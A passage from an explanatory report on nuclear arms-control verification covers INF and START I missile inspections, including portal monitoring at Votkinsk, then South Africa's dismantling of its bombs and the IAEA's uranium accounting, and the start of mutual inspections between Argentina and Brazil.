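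Sokov's list of unlearned lessons is gloomier. Cold War governments took political will for granted, and later ones found that two states can share an interest in limits and still not start talking. Arms control also cannot be separated from the rest of a relationship. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter withdrew a finished treaty on long-range weapons from the Senate's consideration, and the talks that began in 1981 did not prevent the war scare of 1983. Sokov believes that the Cuban crisis left both alliances afraid of any direct clash, that this fear made agreement much easier, and that it has since weakened. He argues that Russia and the West each now hope to win their conflict soon, and that rivals who expect an early victory see little point in stabilising the contest.

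## How did American and Soviet inspectors check each other's missiles?

Governments had little practice at inspecting each other when the INF Treaty came into force on 1 June 1988. The 35 states of the Stockholm agreement made only five inspections in 1987, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to more than 340 in its first year. Its total ban was easier to check than a limit on numbers would have been, because a single missile of the banned class was a violation once the deadline for destruction had passed.

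### Declaring and counting

The two sides began by exchanging lists of their missiles and launchers. An annex to the U.S. State Department's copy of the *INF Treaty* gives these lists base by base, with map coordinates. The Soviet entry for Postavy, for example, shows nine launchers and nine SS-20s, the mobile three-warhead missile that concerned Washington most. Each side updated its list every six months and gave 30 days' notice before destroying anything.

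Inspectors then checked the lists in baseline inspections, which Lajoie, the first head of the American agency, describes in *The INF Treaty*. From 1 July 1988 his teams had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet facilities at 117 locations, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, or about two inspections a day. The Soviet Union had 31 American facilities to check. Soviet officials at first said that an SS-20 was too unstable to take out of its canister. They later took one out and separated its two stages, and the Americans weighed and measured the stages with their own instruments.

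The timetable for a visit left the host little time to hide anything. The inspecting side announced a visit at least 16 hours before its team landed, but did not name the site until at least four hours after. The host then had one hour to stop all missiles covered by the treaty from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could stay for 24 hours, or 32 if their escorts agreed.

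On site, inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold the smallest banned item, but had no right to open anything smaller, such as a filing cabinet. They could use tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, but only their escorts could take photographs, using instant cameras that produced a print for each side. The size rule addressed the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe by letting inspectors see what they needed while keeping them away from most other things.

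### Destroying the missiles and checking the bases

Destroying the 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles took three years. According to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, and the Soviets blew up the last of them in front of American inspectors in May 1991. Soviet crews used explosives at their main sites. The Americans bolted Pershing rocket motors to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings, and they sawed their cruise missiles in half. The treaty even specified where to cut the trucks that launched the missiles. For the Soviet SS-12, crews had to cut off at least 1.1 metres of chassis behind the rear axle, which made the truck useless as a launcher but left most of it intact.

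When a base had got rid of its missiles, a close-out inspection confirmed that it could no longer support them. The host could then use the base for other weapons. Short-notice visits guarded against a quiet return, and each side could make 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the numbers up to June 1994:

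| Inspection | Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a base had ended its missile work | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Recheck current and former sites | 105 | 105 |

The quotas allowed exactly 105 short-notice visits in those six years, so each side had used its full quota. The Americans made more of the other visits because the Soviet Union had more sites and more missiles. For the full 13 years, the State Department gives totals of 851 American and 540 Soviet or successor-state inspections. This conflicts with the official 1994 table, which already has 554 on the Soviet side. That figure includes 279 entries for permanent monitoring at a factory gate, which the later total probably counts differently.

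Between visits, each side watched the other's missiles by satellite. The treaty barred both sides from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding missiles from them, apart from normal shelters and training in the field. For up to three years, each side could also make six requests a year for the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for its longer-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to roll the missiles into the open and had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request.

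### The gate at Votkinsk

Ordinary inspections did not cover missile factories, and the one at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, posed a special problem. It had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, but inside the canister the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

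The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live outside the factory for 13 years and watch everything that came out. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988. A few officers ran the site, and most of the others were civilian contractors. Large loads could leave only through one gate, with one road and one railway line, and the factory had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to be an SS-20. Sensors in the ground raised an alarm when a vehicle approached, and an infrared device compared its outline with an SS-20's. If the factory declared that a large vehicle held no missile, the Americans could look inside. If it declared a missile, they measured the railcar and the canister, and eight times a year they could have the end of a canister opened.

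Eight openings a year made large-scale cheating risky. Suppose the factory shipped 80 missiles a year and 20 of them were disguised SS-20s. Eight random openings would miss all 20 only about 9 per cent of the time. They would miss a single disguised missile 90 per cent of the time, but one extra SS-20 would hardly have changed the military balance in Europe. At first Lajoie's inspectors learned less from each opening than this calculation assumes, because they found it hard to see past the third stage to the second.

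The Americans wanted an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to detect what Lajoie called "a missile inside of a missile", an SS-20 in a sleeve that made it look like an SS-25. He admitted that the Soviets were unlikely to try this at a factory with 30 Americans at its gate. Using the machine also meant scanning the SS-25, one of the newest Soviet intercontinental missiles, to verify a treaty that did not cover it.

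The X-ray machine caused the worst dispute of the monitoring. According to Harahan's history, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the American commander asked to scan a railcar on 1 March 1990. Soviet officials, who had raised objections about X-ray safety and the storage of the recordings, refused. The railcar sat under American watch in a building at the gate until 9 March, when the Soviet side moved it out unscanned. Before it left, the Americans had the canister opened, as the treaty allowed. Lifflander (2015), in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, says it held an intercontinental missile. Two more railcars left unscanned the same day. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both capitals spent five days at the site, and by the end of the month the machine was running under revised procedures.

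The Americans never had the right to enter the factory or to take a missile out of its canister. They lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave, and were always escorted when they did. An American nurse who worked there from 1991 wrote that the Soviet, and later Russian, side refused these requests about as often as it granted them.

At the bases, where missiles had already received their warheads, inspectors could not open a canister that the host declared to hold an SS-25, but they could measure it and hold a radiation detector against it. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 one, so the two gave off different patterns of radiation.

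### The Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, but for the sake of reciprocity the treaty let Soviet inspectors monitor the gate of a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. Twenty-one inspectors arrived on the same day the Americans reached Votkinsk. The Hercules Corporation, which still made other motors at the plant, put a double fence two miles long around the site. Each week 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles passed in and out, and the inspectors checked any cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres.

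The Soviets had the right to install an X-ray machine at Magna but chose not to. They probably learned little there beyond what they could have guessed, since the Pershing line had already closed. But Magna gave Moscow a right that matched the American one, and it made both governments think about how they wanted their own inspectors to live and work. Harahan notes that what one side did at one gate affected what happened at the other.

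### What START I added

START I, which came into force in December 1994, limited long-range missiles instead of banning them, which is harder to verify. Russia was allowed some SS-25s, so an inspector who found one at a base could not tell from that alone whether Russia was complying. The treaty's inspection protocol ran to 74 pages, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole verification system as by far the most detailed up to that time.

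Each mobile missile also had a unique identifier, a serial number that worked like a car's number plate. Monitors at Votkinsk wrote down the number of every SS-25 that left the factory, so that a missile with an unknown number would stand out later. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that monitors counted at the factory because mobile missiles are designed to be hard to find, and a state could build extra ones in preparation for a breakout.

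The treaties set rules for counting weapons. Under START I, the first stage of a missile kept in separate stages counted as a whole missile, so a state could not reduce its total by taking missiles apart. Under a similar rule in the INF Treaty, an SS-20 canister counted as a missile unless the owner proved it empty. START I also assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber. These numbers could differ widely from the real ones, especially for bombers. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

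Inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than its type allowed, even though the warheads were covered. A 2007 document from the U.S. Department of Defense sets out the steps for the SS-25. Before the host put a cover over the warhead, inspectors examined a wire cable that ran through parts of the cover, sealed the cable's ends with their own seal and measured the cover's rigid parts. They could then be fairly confident that the cover was not hiding a second warhead.

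START I also required each side to share telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. With a few exceptions, both sides had to broadcast it without encryption and hand over the recordings. Analysts could use these data to estimate how much weight a missile carried and how many warheads it was built to release.

A standing commission dealt with disputes and technical questions. The INF Treaty had set the precedent with its Special Verification Commission, which met 26 times in 13 years and agreed on 16 amendments to the inspection rules. A U.S. Department of Defense list of the agreements that followed START I has more than fifty items, including equipment for playing back telemetry and the types of aircraft that could carry inspectors. Most of this work was dull, but without it a dispute like the one over the X-ray machine would have gone straight to foreign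 ministers.

*Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had taken over the American work, reports that the monitors at Votkinsk could only measure and look after the INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001. START I did not let them keep using the X-ray machine. By then there were no Russian monitors doing the same work in the United States. Russia's right to monitor a second plant in Utah had ended in April 2001, a year after Washington gave notice that it had stopped making the missile assembled there. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until START I expired in December 2009. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Republicans feared their departure would cripple efforts to verify Russian reductions, while Democrats blamed the departure on an agreement made by the previous administration.

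### Why nobody counted the warheads

Both treaties counted missiles and launchers because these are large and slow to build, and because satellites can see many of the places where they are kept. Warheads are harder to track because one fits in an ordinary van. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, an inspector would have to measure its radiation closely, which could reveal its design. A warhead without a missile is also much less of a threat to a distant country, so counting missiles covered most of the danger on terms both sides could accept.

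Both treaties let each side keep its warheads. INF rules allowed the owner to remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before a missile was destroyed. START I required the owner to take the warheads off first, and the *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* states that the treaty did not restrict their later use. Inspectors never watched a warhead being dismantled under either treaty. A state that kept its warheads, and missiles with room for more of them, could rearm faster than one would expect from the treaty numbers, and it would break no rule until it did so.

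The most obvious way to cheat on the INF Treaty was to leave missiles off the list and store them at an undeclared site. Lajoie stressed that the inspection system was not "an anyplace, anytime" system, and that his teams could visit only declared sites. They also could not inspect the sites where each side launched research rockets. The monitors at Votkinsk would have missed a second assembly line in another city. In all these cases, detection would have depended on satellites, spies and defectors.

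A few dozen hidden SS-20s might well have gone unnoticed. A force that Moscow could rely on would have been harder to hide, because its crews would have needed practice and its missiles occasional test flights. The INF system was good at checking whether the declarations were correct but weaker at checking whether they were complete. Both sides could accept that weakness while they kept thousands of other warheads that could reach the same targets.

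Some missiles were legally exempt from inspection. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a scholarly chapter, West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had shorter-range missiles of their own. Their governments chose to destroy these between 1991 and 2002, outside the INF system. Inspections also ended long before the ban did. When Washington accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, the right to inspect Russian INF sites had expired 13 years earlier.

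### Measuring how intrusive a treaty is

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) compare treaties using a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, held at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, Sweden. The parties' own inspectors did the checking in 95 per cent of cases in two-party treaties, while international inspectors did it in 47 per cent of cases in treaties with many members. The database's ten promises not to interfere with satellites all appear in two-party treaties.

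Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, went further and gave 31 agreements in the same database a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2)
- how deep inspectors can go (weight 2)
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them (weight 1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (weight 1.5)
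- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (lower weight)
- provisions on satellites and similar means (lower weight)

START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by its 2010 successor, New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the others, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than how dangerous the weapons are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict checks because each had the same incentive and ability to demand them.

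That conclusion is plausible, but the scores only weakly support it. The team produced them during a two-day research event and chose the weights by its own judgement, though an online tool lets readers change them. The ranking also depends heavily on the treaties' written terms. START I ranks above the INF Treaty, although START I's monitors at Votkinsk had no X-ray machine. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, yet it lets observers go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. The scores also don't measure whether states use their rights. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect is backed by a great power, whereas Washington and Moscow used all their short-notice visits year after year.

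## Why did South Africa give up its nuclear weapons, and how was that verified?

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed all of them. It dismantled them in secret in 1990 and 1991 and admitted to them in March 1993. Because the weapons were gone before inspectors arrived, the inspectors mainly had to judge whether a government that had hidden a bomb programme for well over a decade was still hiding part of it. This question of completeness was also the weak point of the American and Soviet missile inspections.

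### Six bombs and an unfinished seventh

The programme grew out of the country's uranium mining. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. South Africa's nuclear power station needed uranium enriched to 3.25 per cent, and its bombs needed 80 per cent or more. The government wanted to sell its uranium enriched, and in 1971 it began building a pilot plant, the Y-Plant, near Pretoria. In the same year a minister approved research on nuclear explosives for mining, which the United States had also pursued. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that later dismantled the bombs, says the programme's official purpose changed from mining to deterrence in about 1977. That year Soviet satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the government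 abandoned it under pressure from the great powers.

The Y-Plant produced its first highly enriched uranium (HEU) in January 1978. South Africa's bombs were of the gun type, which fires one piece of uranium into another to set off the explosion. This design uses a lot of uranium but is so simple that the United States dropped such a bomb on Hiroshima without testing it first. South Africa planned seven bombs and completed six.

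The arsenal was weaker than that number suggests. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) draws on his visits as a weapons engineer for the IAEA and counts one device fit only for an underground test and five that an aircraft could carry. A safety defect delayed the work from about 1982, and most of the usable bombs were ready only in 1988 and 1989, when the war they were meant for was ending.

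Stumpf puts the cost of the program at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about 200 million dollars at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand had lost much of its value by then, so the cost in dollars when the money was spent was higher. It was still a small fraction of what Iraq reportedly spent on its own attempt, and an industrial country could have afforded to start again.

### A threat addressed to friends

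In April 1978 the government approved a three-phase strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an outside force, such as the Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola, threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States or other powers that it had the bomb. If they still did not step in, it would announce its bombs or explode one underground. The threat was meant to frighten Western governments into helping. Stumpf says that the government never planned to use the bombs in battle, because it expected massive retaliation, and that it never went beyond the first phase.

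*South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) describes how some 12,000 Cuban troops moved towards the border of Namibia, which South Africa then ruled, in 1988. Eight days after a ceasefire in August, the South African foreign minister told reporters in Vienna that his country could make a bomb if it wanted to. Over the next two months, engineers reopened a test shaft in the Kalahari and built a shed to hide the work. Pabian shows that the shed went up after the ceasefire, not in 1987 as the first official accounts had it, so it was probably insurance in case the peace failed. A South African scholar had argued instead that the implied threat drove the Cubans out of Angola.

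South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. Angola and Cuba had none to give up in return. The December 1988 settlement traded the withdrawal of Cuban troops for Namibia's independence and did not cover South Africa's bombs, which the government had never acknowledged. In Powell's terms, disarming shifted very little power to anyone, so the commitment problem hardly arose. South Africa did not have to fear that a neighbour would exploit the absence of the bombs, but it did have to convince the rest of the world that they were gone.

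### Why did de Klerk end the programme?

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, immediately asked for a plan to dismantle the bombs, and approved it in November. The best-supported explanation is that the danger had passed. Stumpf and Pabian both stress the peace in Angola and Namibia, which was settled nine months before de Klerk took office. De Klerk himself said that a nuclear deterrent had become "not only superfluous, but in fact an obstacle" to better foreign relations. Pabian also mentions the collapse of the Soviet Union, but that happened two years after the decision, and in 1989 de Klerk could see only that Moscow was retreating.

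De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. According to Barletta and Ellington's chronology in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1999), he told senior advisers in September 1989 that this would require dismantling both apartheid and the bombs. Stumpf explains that earlier governments had seen no point in joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five member states promise not to have nuclear weapons, because they expected other countries to keep shunning South Africa as long as its racial policies lasted. Once reform was under way, membership was worth having. De Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main black opposition movement, on 2 February 1990, the day after the Y-Plant closed. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament* likewise lists isolation, the end of the fighting over Namibia and the movement towards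 majority rule as reasons for disarming.

The most contested motive is that the white government did not want to leave bombs to its successor. Pabian thinks it must have worried about "nuclear inheritance" by a radical faction, black or white, but notes that it never officially admitted this. The evidence is thin. One unnamed official told researchers that concern about the future had led the government to join the treaty. Press reports that an ANC government might pass uranium to Libya or Cuba to repay old debts date from late 1992, after the bombs were gone. The government also kept the several hundred kilograms of uranium, which passed to Nelson Mandela's government in 1994. But the new government did not inherit finished bombs or a full set of drawings. Destroying the drawings makes more sense as a precaution against a successor than as a way to impress foreign governments, which would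 have liked to see them.

Kelley adds that the bombs had little military use and that the armed forces probably saw them as a liability. He points out that the previous president, P. W. Botha, had capped the programme at seven bombs in 1985. But the cap did not mean that the government had decided to disarm. Armscor, the state arms company that built the bombs, opened a new laboratory for more advanced designs in 1988, and according to Barletta and Ellington it planned to replace all seven bombs by 2000. The peace made disarmament safe, and the wish to rejoin the world best explains why de Klerk acted so soon after taking office. Fear of the next government may also have hurried him, but nobody has proved it.

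### Dismantling in secret

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 1990 | The Y-Plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk gives the written order to end the programme |
| July 1990 | Engineers begin dismantling the first bomb |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last weapons uranium returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation, at night |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa signs its safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
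| 30 October 1991 | It declares its nuclear material and facilities |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the bombs |

The engineers could have disabled the whole arsenal quickly by first removing half of every bomb, but de Klerk chose to have them dismantle one complete bomb at a time. Barletta and Ellington report that this kept a deterrent in place until the last bomb was taken apart. Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor whom de Klerk appointed as independent auditor, thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to the decision to disarm. So even a government with no nuclear-armed neighbour wanted to keep some protection while it disarmed.

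Kelley believes the hedge went further, and that the engineers removed the uranium but kept the rest of the weapons intact in storage until 1993 so that the programme could restart. Stumpf says the dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. Stumpf was in charge and had a reputation to protect, but Kelley did not see the sites until 1993. Mouton's audit does not settle this, because he mainly checked the return of the uranium and did not oversee the destruction of the other parts. The disagreement is less alarming than it sounds, because the uranium was under IAEA safeguards from the autumn of 1991 and the empty bombs were useless without it.

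The government had no legal duty to reveal its bombs, because the NPT applies only from the day a state joins and South Africa had built and dismantled them before then. Secrecy let it finish dismantling them without foreign governments demanding a say, and without a public quarrel at home while it was negotiating the end of white rule. Stumpf complains about the outside pressure that came later, which he says could have derailed the whole process in other circumstances.

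The secrecy also raised suspicion. South Africa's declaration of October 1991 included a large, unexplained stock of HEU, and observers guessed correctly where it had come from. ANC members argued that signing the treaty was not enough, which was reasonable, since Iraq had signed it and cheated. In September 1992 the IAEA reported discrepancies in the uranium accounts, and in October inspectors found testing equipment in an abandoned building that suggested weapons research. For the first 16 months, inspectors were checking the accounts of a bomb programme that South Africa had not admitted to, and no outsider had watched the bombs being dismantled.

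### Counting the uranium

In September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked its director general to check that South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors normally start from a declared stock and follow it forward, but here they had to work backwards through some fifteen years of production to establish how much HEU the Y-Plant had made. If it had made more than South Africa declared, the missing material might be in a hidden bomb.

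The method relies on enrichment not destroying uranium-235. An enrichment plant divides its feed into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of waste, called depleted uranium, which still contains some uranium-235. Any uranium-235 that went in and is not in the waste must be in the product, apart from some losses in the plant. To see the difficulty, suppose a plant has taken in 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium and its operator declares 200 kilograms of HEU.

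| | Weight (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium in | 100,000 | 0.711% | 711 |
| Declared HEU | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Waste, if the declaration is complete | 99,800 | 0.532% | 531 |
| Waste, if the plant has hidden 56 kg of HEU | 99,744 | 0.482% | 481 |

The hidden 56 kilograms would be enough for about one gun-type bomb, but its absence changes the average composition of the waste by only five hundredths of a percentage point. There is so much waste that inspectors whose measurements are off by that much cannot tell whether a plant has kept a bomb's worth. Weighing the waste is little help, because hiding the material changes the total by only 56 kilograms in nearly 100 tonnes.

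The real numbers were worse, partly because nobody had thought the depleted uranium worth measuring carefully. The operators had filled the cylinders in layers over many years, while the uranium-235 content of the waste varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. They had never mixed the contents, so a single sample was a poor guide to a whole cylinder. Stumpf mentions more than 270 cylinders and admits that they held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did.

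Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, used figures released by South African officials to calculate the uncertainty in the amount of uranium-235 left in the waste. The waste averaged 0.456 per cent uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Across about 370 tonnes of waste, that standard error equals 263 kilograms of uranium-235. The usual margin of two standard errors is 526 kilograms, roughly the amount in ten gun-type bombs.

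The officials also said that this margin was over five times the gap between the HEU South Africa had declared and the larger amount calculated. From this Cochran inferred a gap of at most 105 kilograms and probably at least 88, about enough for two bombs. South Africa said the missing uranium was in the waste. Cochran thought this possible but warned that better measurements could just as easily widen the gap as close it. He also argued that South Africa should publish the amount of HEU it held, but it refused, saying that the whole stock was in one place.

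The inspectors stopped relying on the cylinders alone. Over 21 months they compared the plant's operating records with its declared output, period by period. Faked accounts would have had to match years of entries on feed, shutdowns, gas losses and withdrawals, as well as the plant's physical capacity. After South Africa's admission in March 1993, the inspectors could also trace the uranium used in the bombs. In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the Y-Plant could have made matched the declaration.

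The verdict was a judgement that the evidence was consistent, and no measurement ruled out a missing bomb. Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that work on the low-enriched uranium continued after the verdict. An attempt to reconstruct a country's past purchases of AI chips would face the same limit, because chips can be counted exactly but their owner can edit the records.

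Some outsiders continued to doubt the IAEA's conclusion. Cirincione (2004) wrote a decade later that questions would remain until South Africa was completely open about its nuclear complex. Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014) reported that analysts were still divided between those who trusted the South African officials and those who worried about the accounts. Nobody has produced evidence of a hidden bomb, and a false declaration would have had to survive the change of government in 1994, when Mandela's ministers had good reason to expose the old regime. This makes the IAEA's conclusion more likely to be right than its measurements alone would.

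### Visits anywhere, any time

South Africa offered far more access than the treaty required. Stumpf quotes a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The IAEA had no legal right to insist on these visits, because the weapons work had ended before South Africa joined the treaty. Three large visits took place between April and August 1993, each with about a dozen people. Many of the visitors came straight from inspecting Iraq and expected to be lied to, while the South Africans feared the visitors would blow up their buildings. Kelley says both sides relaxed within a day or two.

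Most of the team worked on the uranium. The others visited the weapons sites, interviewed engineers and checked what had happened to the equipment. Only Kelley and a Russian contractor who helped in June had clearance to study bomb designs, because the IAEA must not spread such knowledge among its own staff. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) estimates that the weapons work took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium accounts.

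The two sides had agreed beforehand that inspectors could not ask how the armed forces would have delivered the bombs, or who abroad had supplied the programme, because suppliers who had broken sanctions might face prosecution. Kelley thinks neither limit prevented a sound conclusion about South Africa. But the limit on asking about suppliers protected foreign firms that might have supplied other countries too.

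During the visits, inspectors also found a small explosives test site near Potchefstroom that they had not known about, and took away a metal fragment. Laboratory analysis found traces of HEU on it, although the explosives tests should not have involved any. The inspectors questioned their hosts without revealing what they had found. The South Africans explained that they had machined the test parts on the same lathes as the bombs' uranium, which accounted for the traces.

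Verification went better at the Kalahari test site. IAEA inspectors watched Armscor fill the two test shafts with concrete in July 1993, so nobody had to reconstruct that step from old records.

### Kelley's six lessons

Kelley took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and his 2023 paper draws six lessons from all three. The one that comes directly from South Africa is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it properly. South Africa had destroyed its bombs before the IAEA arrived, so inspectors had to rely on indirect evidence. Many of the documents were gone too, and officials destroyed the last papers on nuclear policy on the day of de Klerk's speech. The damage was limited because the engineers had kept a complete manufacturing file for each bomb, from production to destruction, which let outsiders see that the programme had existed and ended.

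This lesson conflicts with another aim of disarmament, because the drawings and spare parts that help a state prove its honesty would also help a later government rebuild the weapons. The state can avoid much of this conflict by letting inspectors who are allowed to see bomb designs examine and record the material before it destroys anything. South Africa could not do this while its programme was secret.

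Kelley's other lessons concern the inspectors more than the inspected:

- Inspectors should not give up rights they have, because they will struggle to get them back. The IAEA has hardly ever used its power to demand special inspections, and in Kelley's view has effectively lost it.
- Teams need people with broad industrial experience, who can recognise a factory's purpose even when it handles no uranium.
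- Inspectors must protect secrets much better than they have done.
- Other states may not welcome the results of a successful disarmament. Some were unwilling, for example, to take in the uranium removed from Iraq.
- Inspectors must act honestly, since nobody will believe their findings if they use their access for spying.

In the late 1990s, the IAEA also lost most of its daily records of the South African visits. Staff found some of them in 2008, but a clerk then destroyed them. Much of what outsiders know about how the inspectors worked now comes from Kelley's memory.

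The agency ended its special monitoring of the old weapons sites in 2004. In 2010, 19 years after South Africa signed its safeguards agreement, the agency formally concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Kelley expects that countries with larger programmes would also need decades, even if they cooperated as fully as South Africa did.

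## How did Argentina and Brazil come to inspect each other?

Argentina and Brazil never had nuclear weapons, but in the 1970s and 1980s each was building plants that could one day have supplied a bomb, and each kept some of them outside international inspection. Argentina was working on enrichment and on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Brazil's army, navy and air force each had a secret laboratory, mostly for research on enrichment. Neither country had joined the NPT, which both thought unfair to states without the bomb. Today each sends inspectors into the other's plants through a joint agency, the only one of its kind.

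The two countries had competed since colonial times, and in the 1970s both armed forces had plans for a war between them. No Brazilian head of state visited Argentina between 1935 and 1980. The CIA saw strong incentives on both sides to build weapons, so it was reasonable to fear a spiral of the kind Jervis described. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript of a 2012 meeting where former officials from both countries, with declassified cables in front of them, discussed why no spiral started. Tension could have turned into an arms race over a dam in the 1970s, Argentina's enrichment of uranium in 1983, or a suspected Brazilian test site in 1986.

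### A dam, a letter and two shafts

Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream from Argentina. Argentina feared that Itaipu would take water from a dam planned further downstream. The quarrel also held up nuclear cooperation. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the inspection proposals, quotes a handwritten 1974 note in which President Ernesto Geisel of Brazil ruled out nuclear cooperation until the two sides had resolved their "pending issues", including Itaipu. Officials drafted a nuclear agreement four times between 1967 and 1979, and each attempt failed.

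In October 1979 the three countries agreed on water levels that allowed both dams. General João Figueiredo, who became president of Brazil that year, had lived in Argentina as a child and made the settlement a personal goal. In May 1980, when both countries were still military dictatorships, he went to Buenos Aires and signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement.

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a secret pilot plant in Patagonia. Its president had written to Brazil's president, Figueiredo, beforehand. The letter soon reached the newspaper Folha de São Paulo, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a bomb. Brazilian officials were surprised, but a diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires studied the plant's electricity supply and concluded that it was too small to run the compressors for enrichment on any significant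 scale. His estimate probably reassured Brazil more than the letter did, because it did not depend on Argentina's word. Brazil still sped up its own enrichment work. Mallea and colleagues leave open how it would have reacted to an industrial-size plant.

In August 1986, Folha de São Paulo revealed that the Brazilian air force had drilled two shafts for nuclear explosions at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon. Brazil gave Argentina an unsigned note saying the shafts were for nuclear waste, which was very probably untrue, and Argentina asked for nothing more. The Brazilian government denied the test site until 1990, when President Fernando Collor sealed one of the shafts in front of the press.

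Argentina could accept a poor explanation because a test shaft is useless without a bomb, and Argentine officials knew that Brazil's enrichment was still on a laboratory scale. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international affairs at Argentina's nuclear energy commission, remembered "some bewilderment" but no sign that a test was close. The officials may have come to remember the shafts as less alarming than they seemed at the time, since participants in an earlier meeting in 1996 had described them as a serious worry. Mallea and colleagues warn that veterans of the process tended to describe it as smoother than the cables show, because both countries still point to its success when outsiders press them to accept more controls.

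### From visits to a treaty, 1985–1991

In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat informally suggested that Brazil and Argentina jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support for the idea at home and had to withdraw it. Both countries would have had to give up the right they claimed to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, of the kind South Africa had once studied.

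Raúl Alfonsín, who had become Argentina's president in December 1983 after the military government fell, then proposed mutual inspections. According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, his foreign ministry wanted to show that neither country was about to make a nuclear explosive, protect both countries' industrial secrets, and make room for joint nuclear projects. The following months were discouraging. Newspapers reported that Brazil's army minister favoured building a bomb, and on 10 October 1985 a Brazilian military aircraft left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu twice.

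Alfonsín met Brazil's new civilian president, José Sarney, at Foz do Iguaçu a month later, and offered on the spot to visit the Itaipu dam with him. Sarney turned down mutual inspections but agreed to a joint declaration that both countries' nuclear programmes were peaceful, and to a working group of officials and experts. He was in a weak position because he had been elected only as vice-president and had taken office after the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, died. He also needed the generals' consent for much of what he did.

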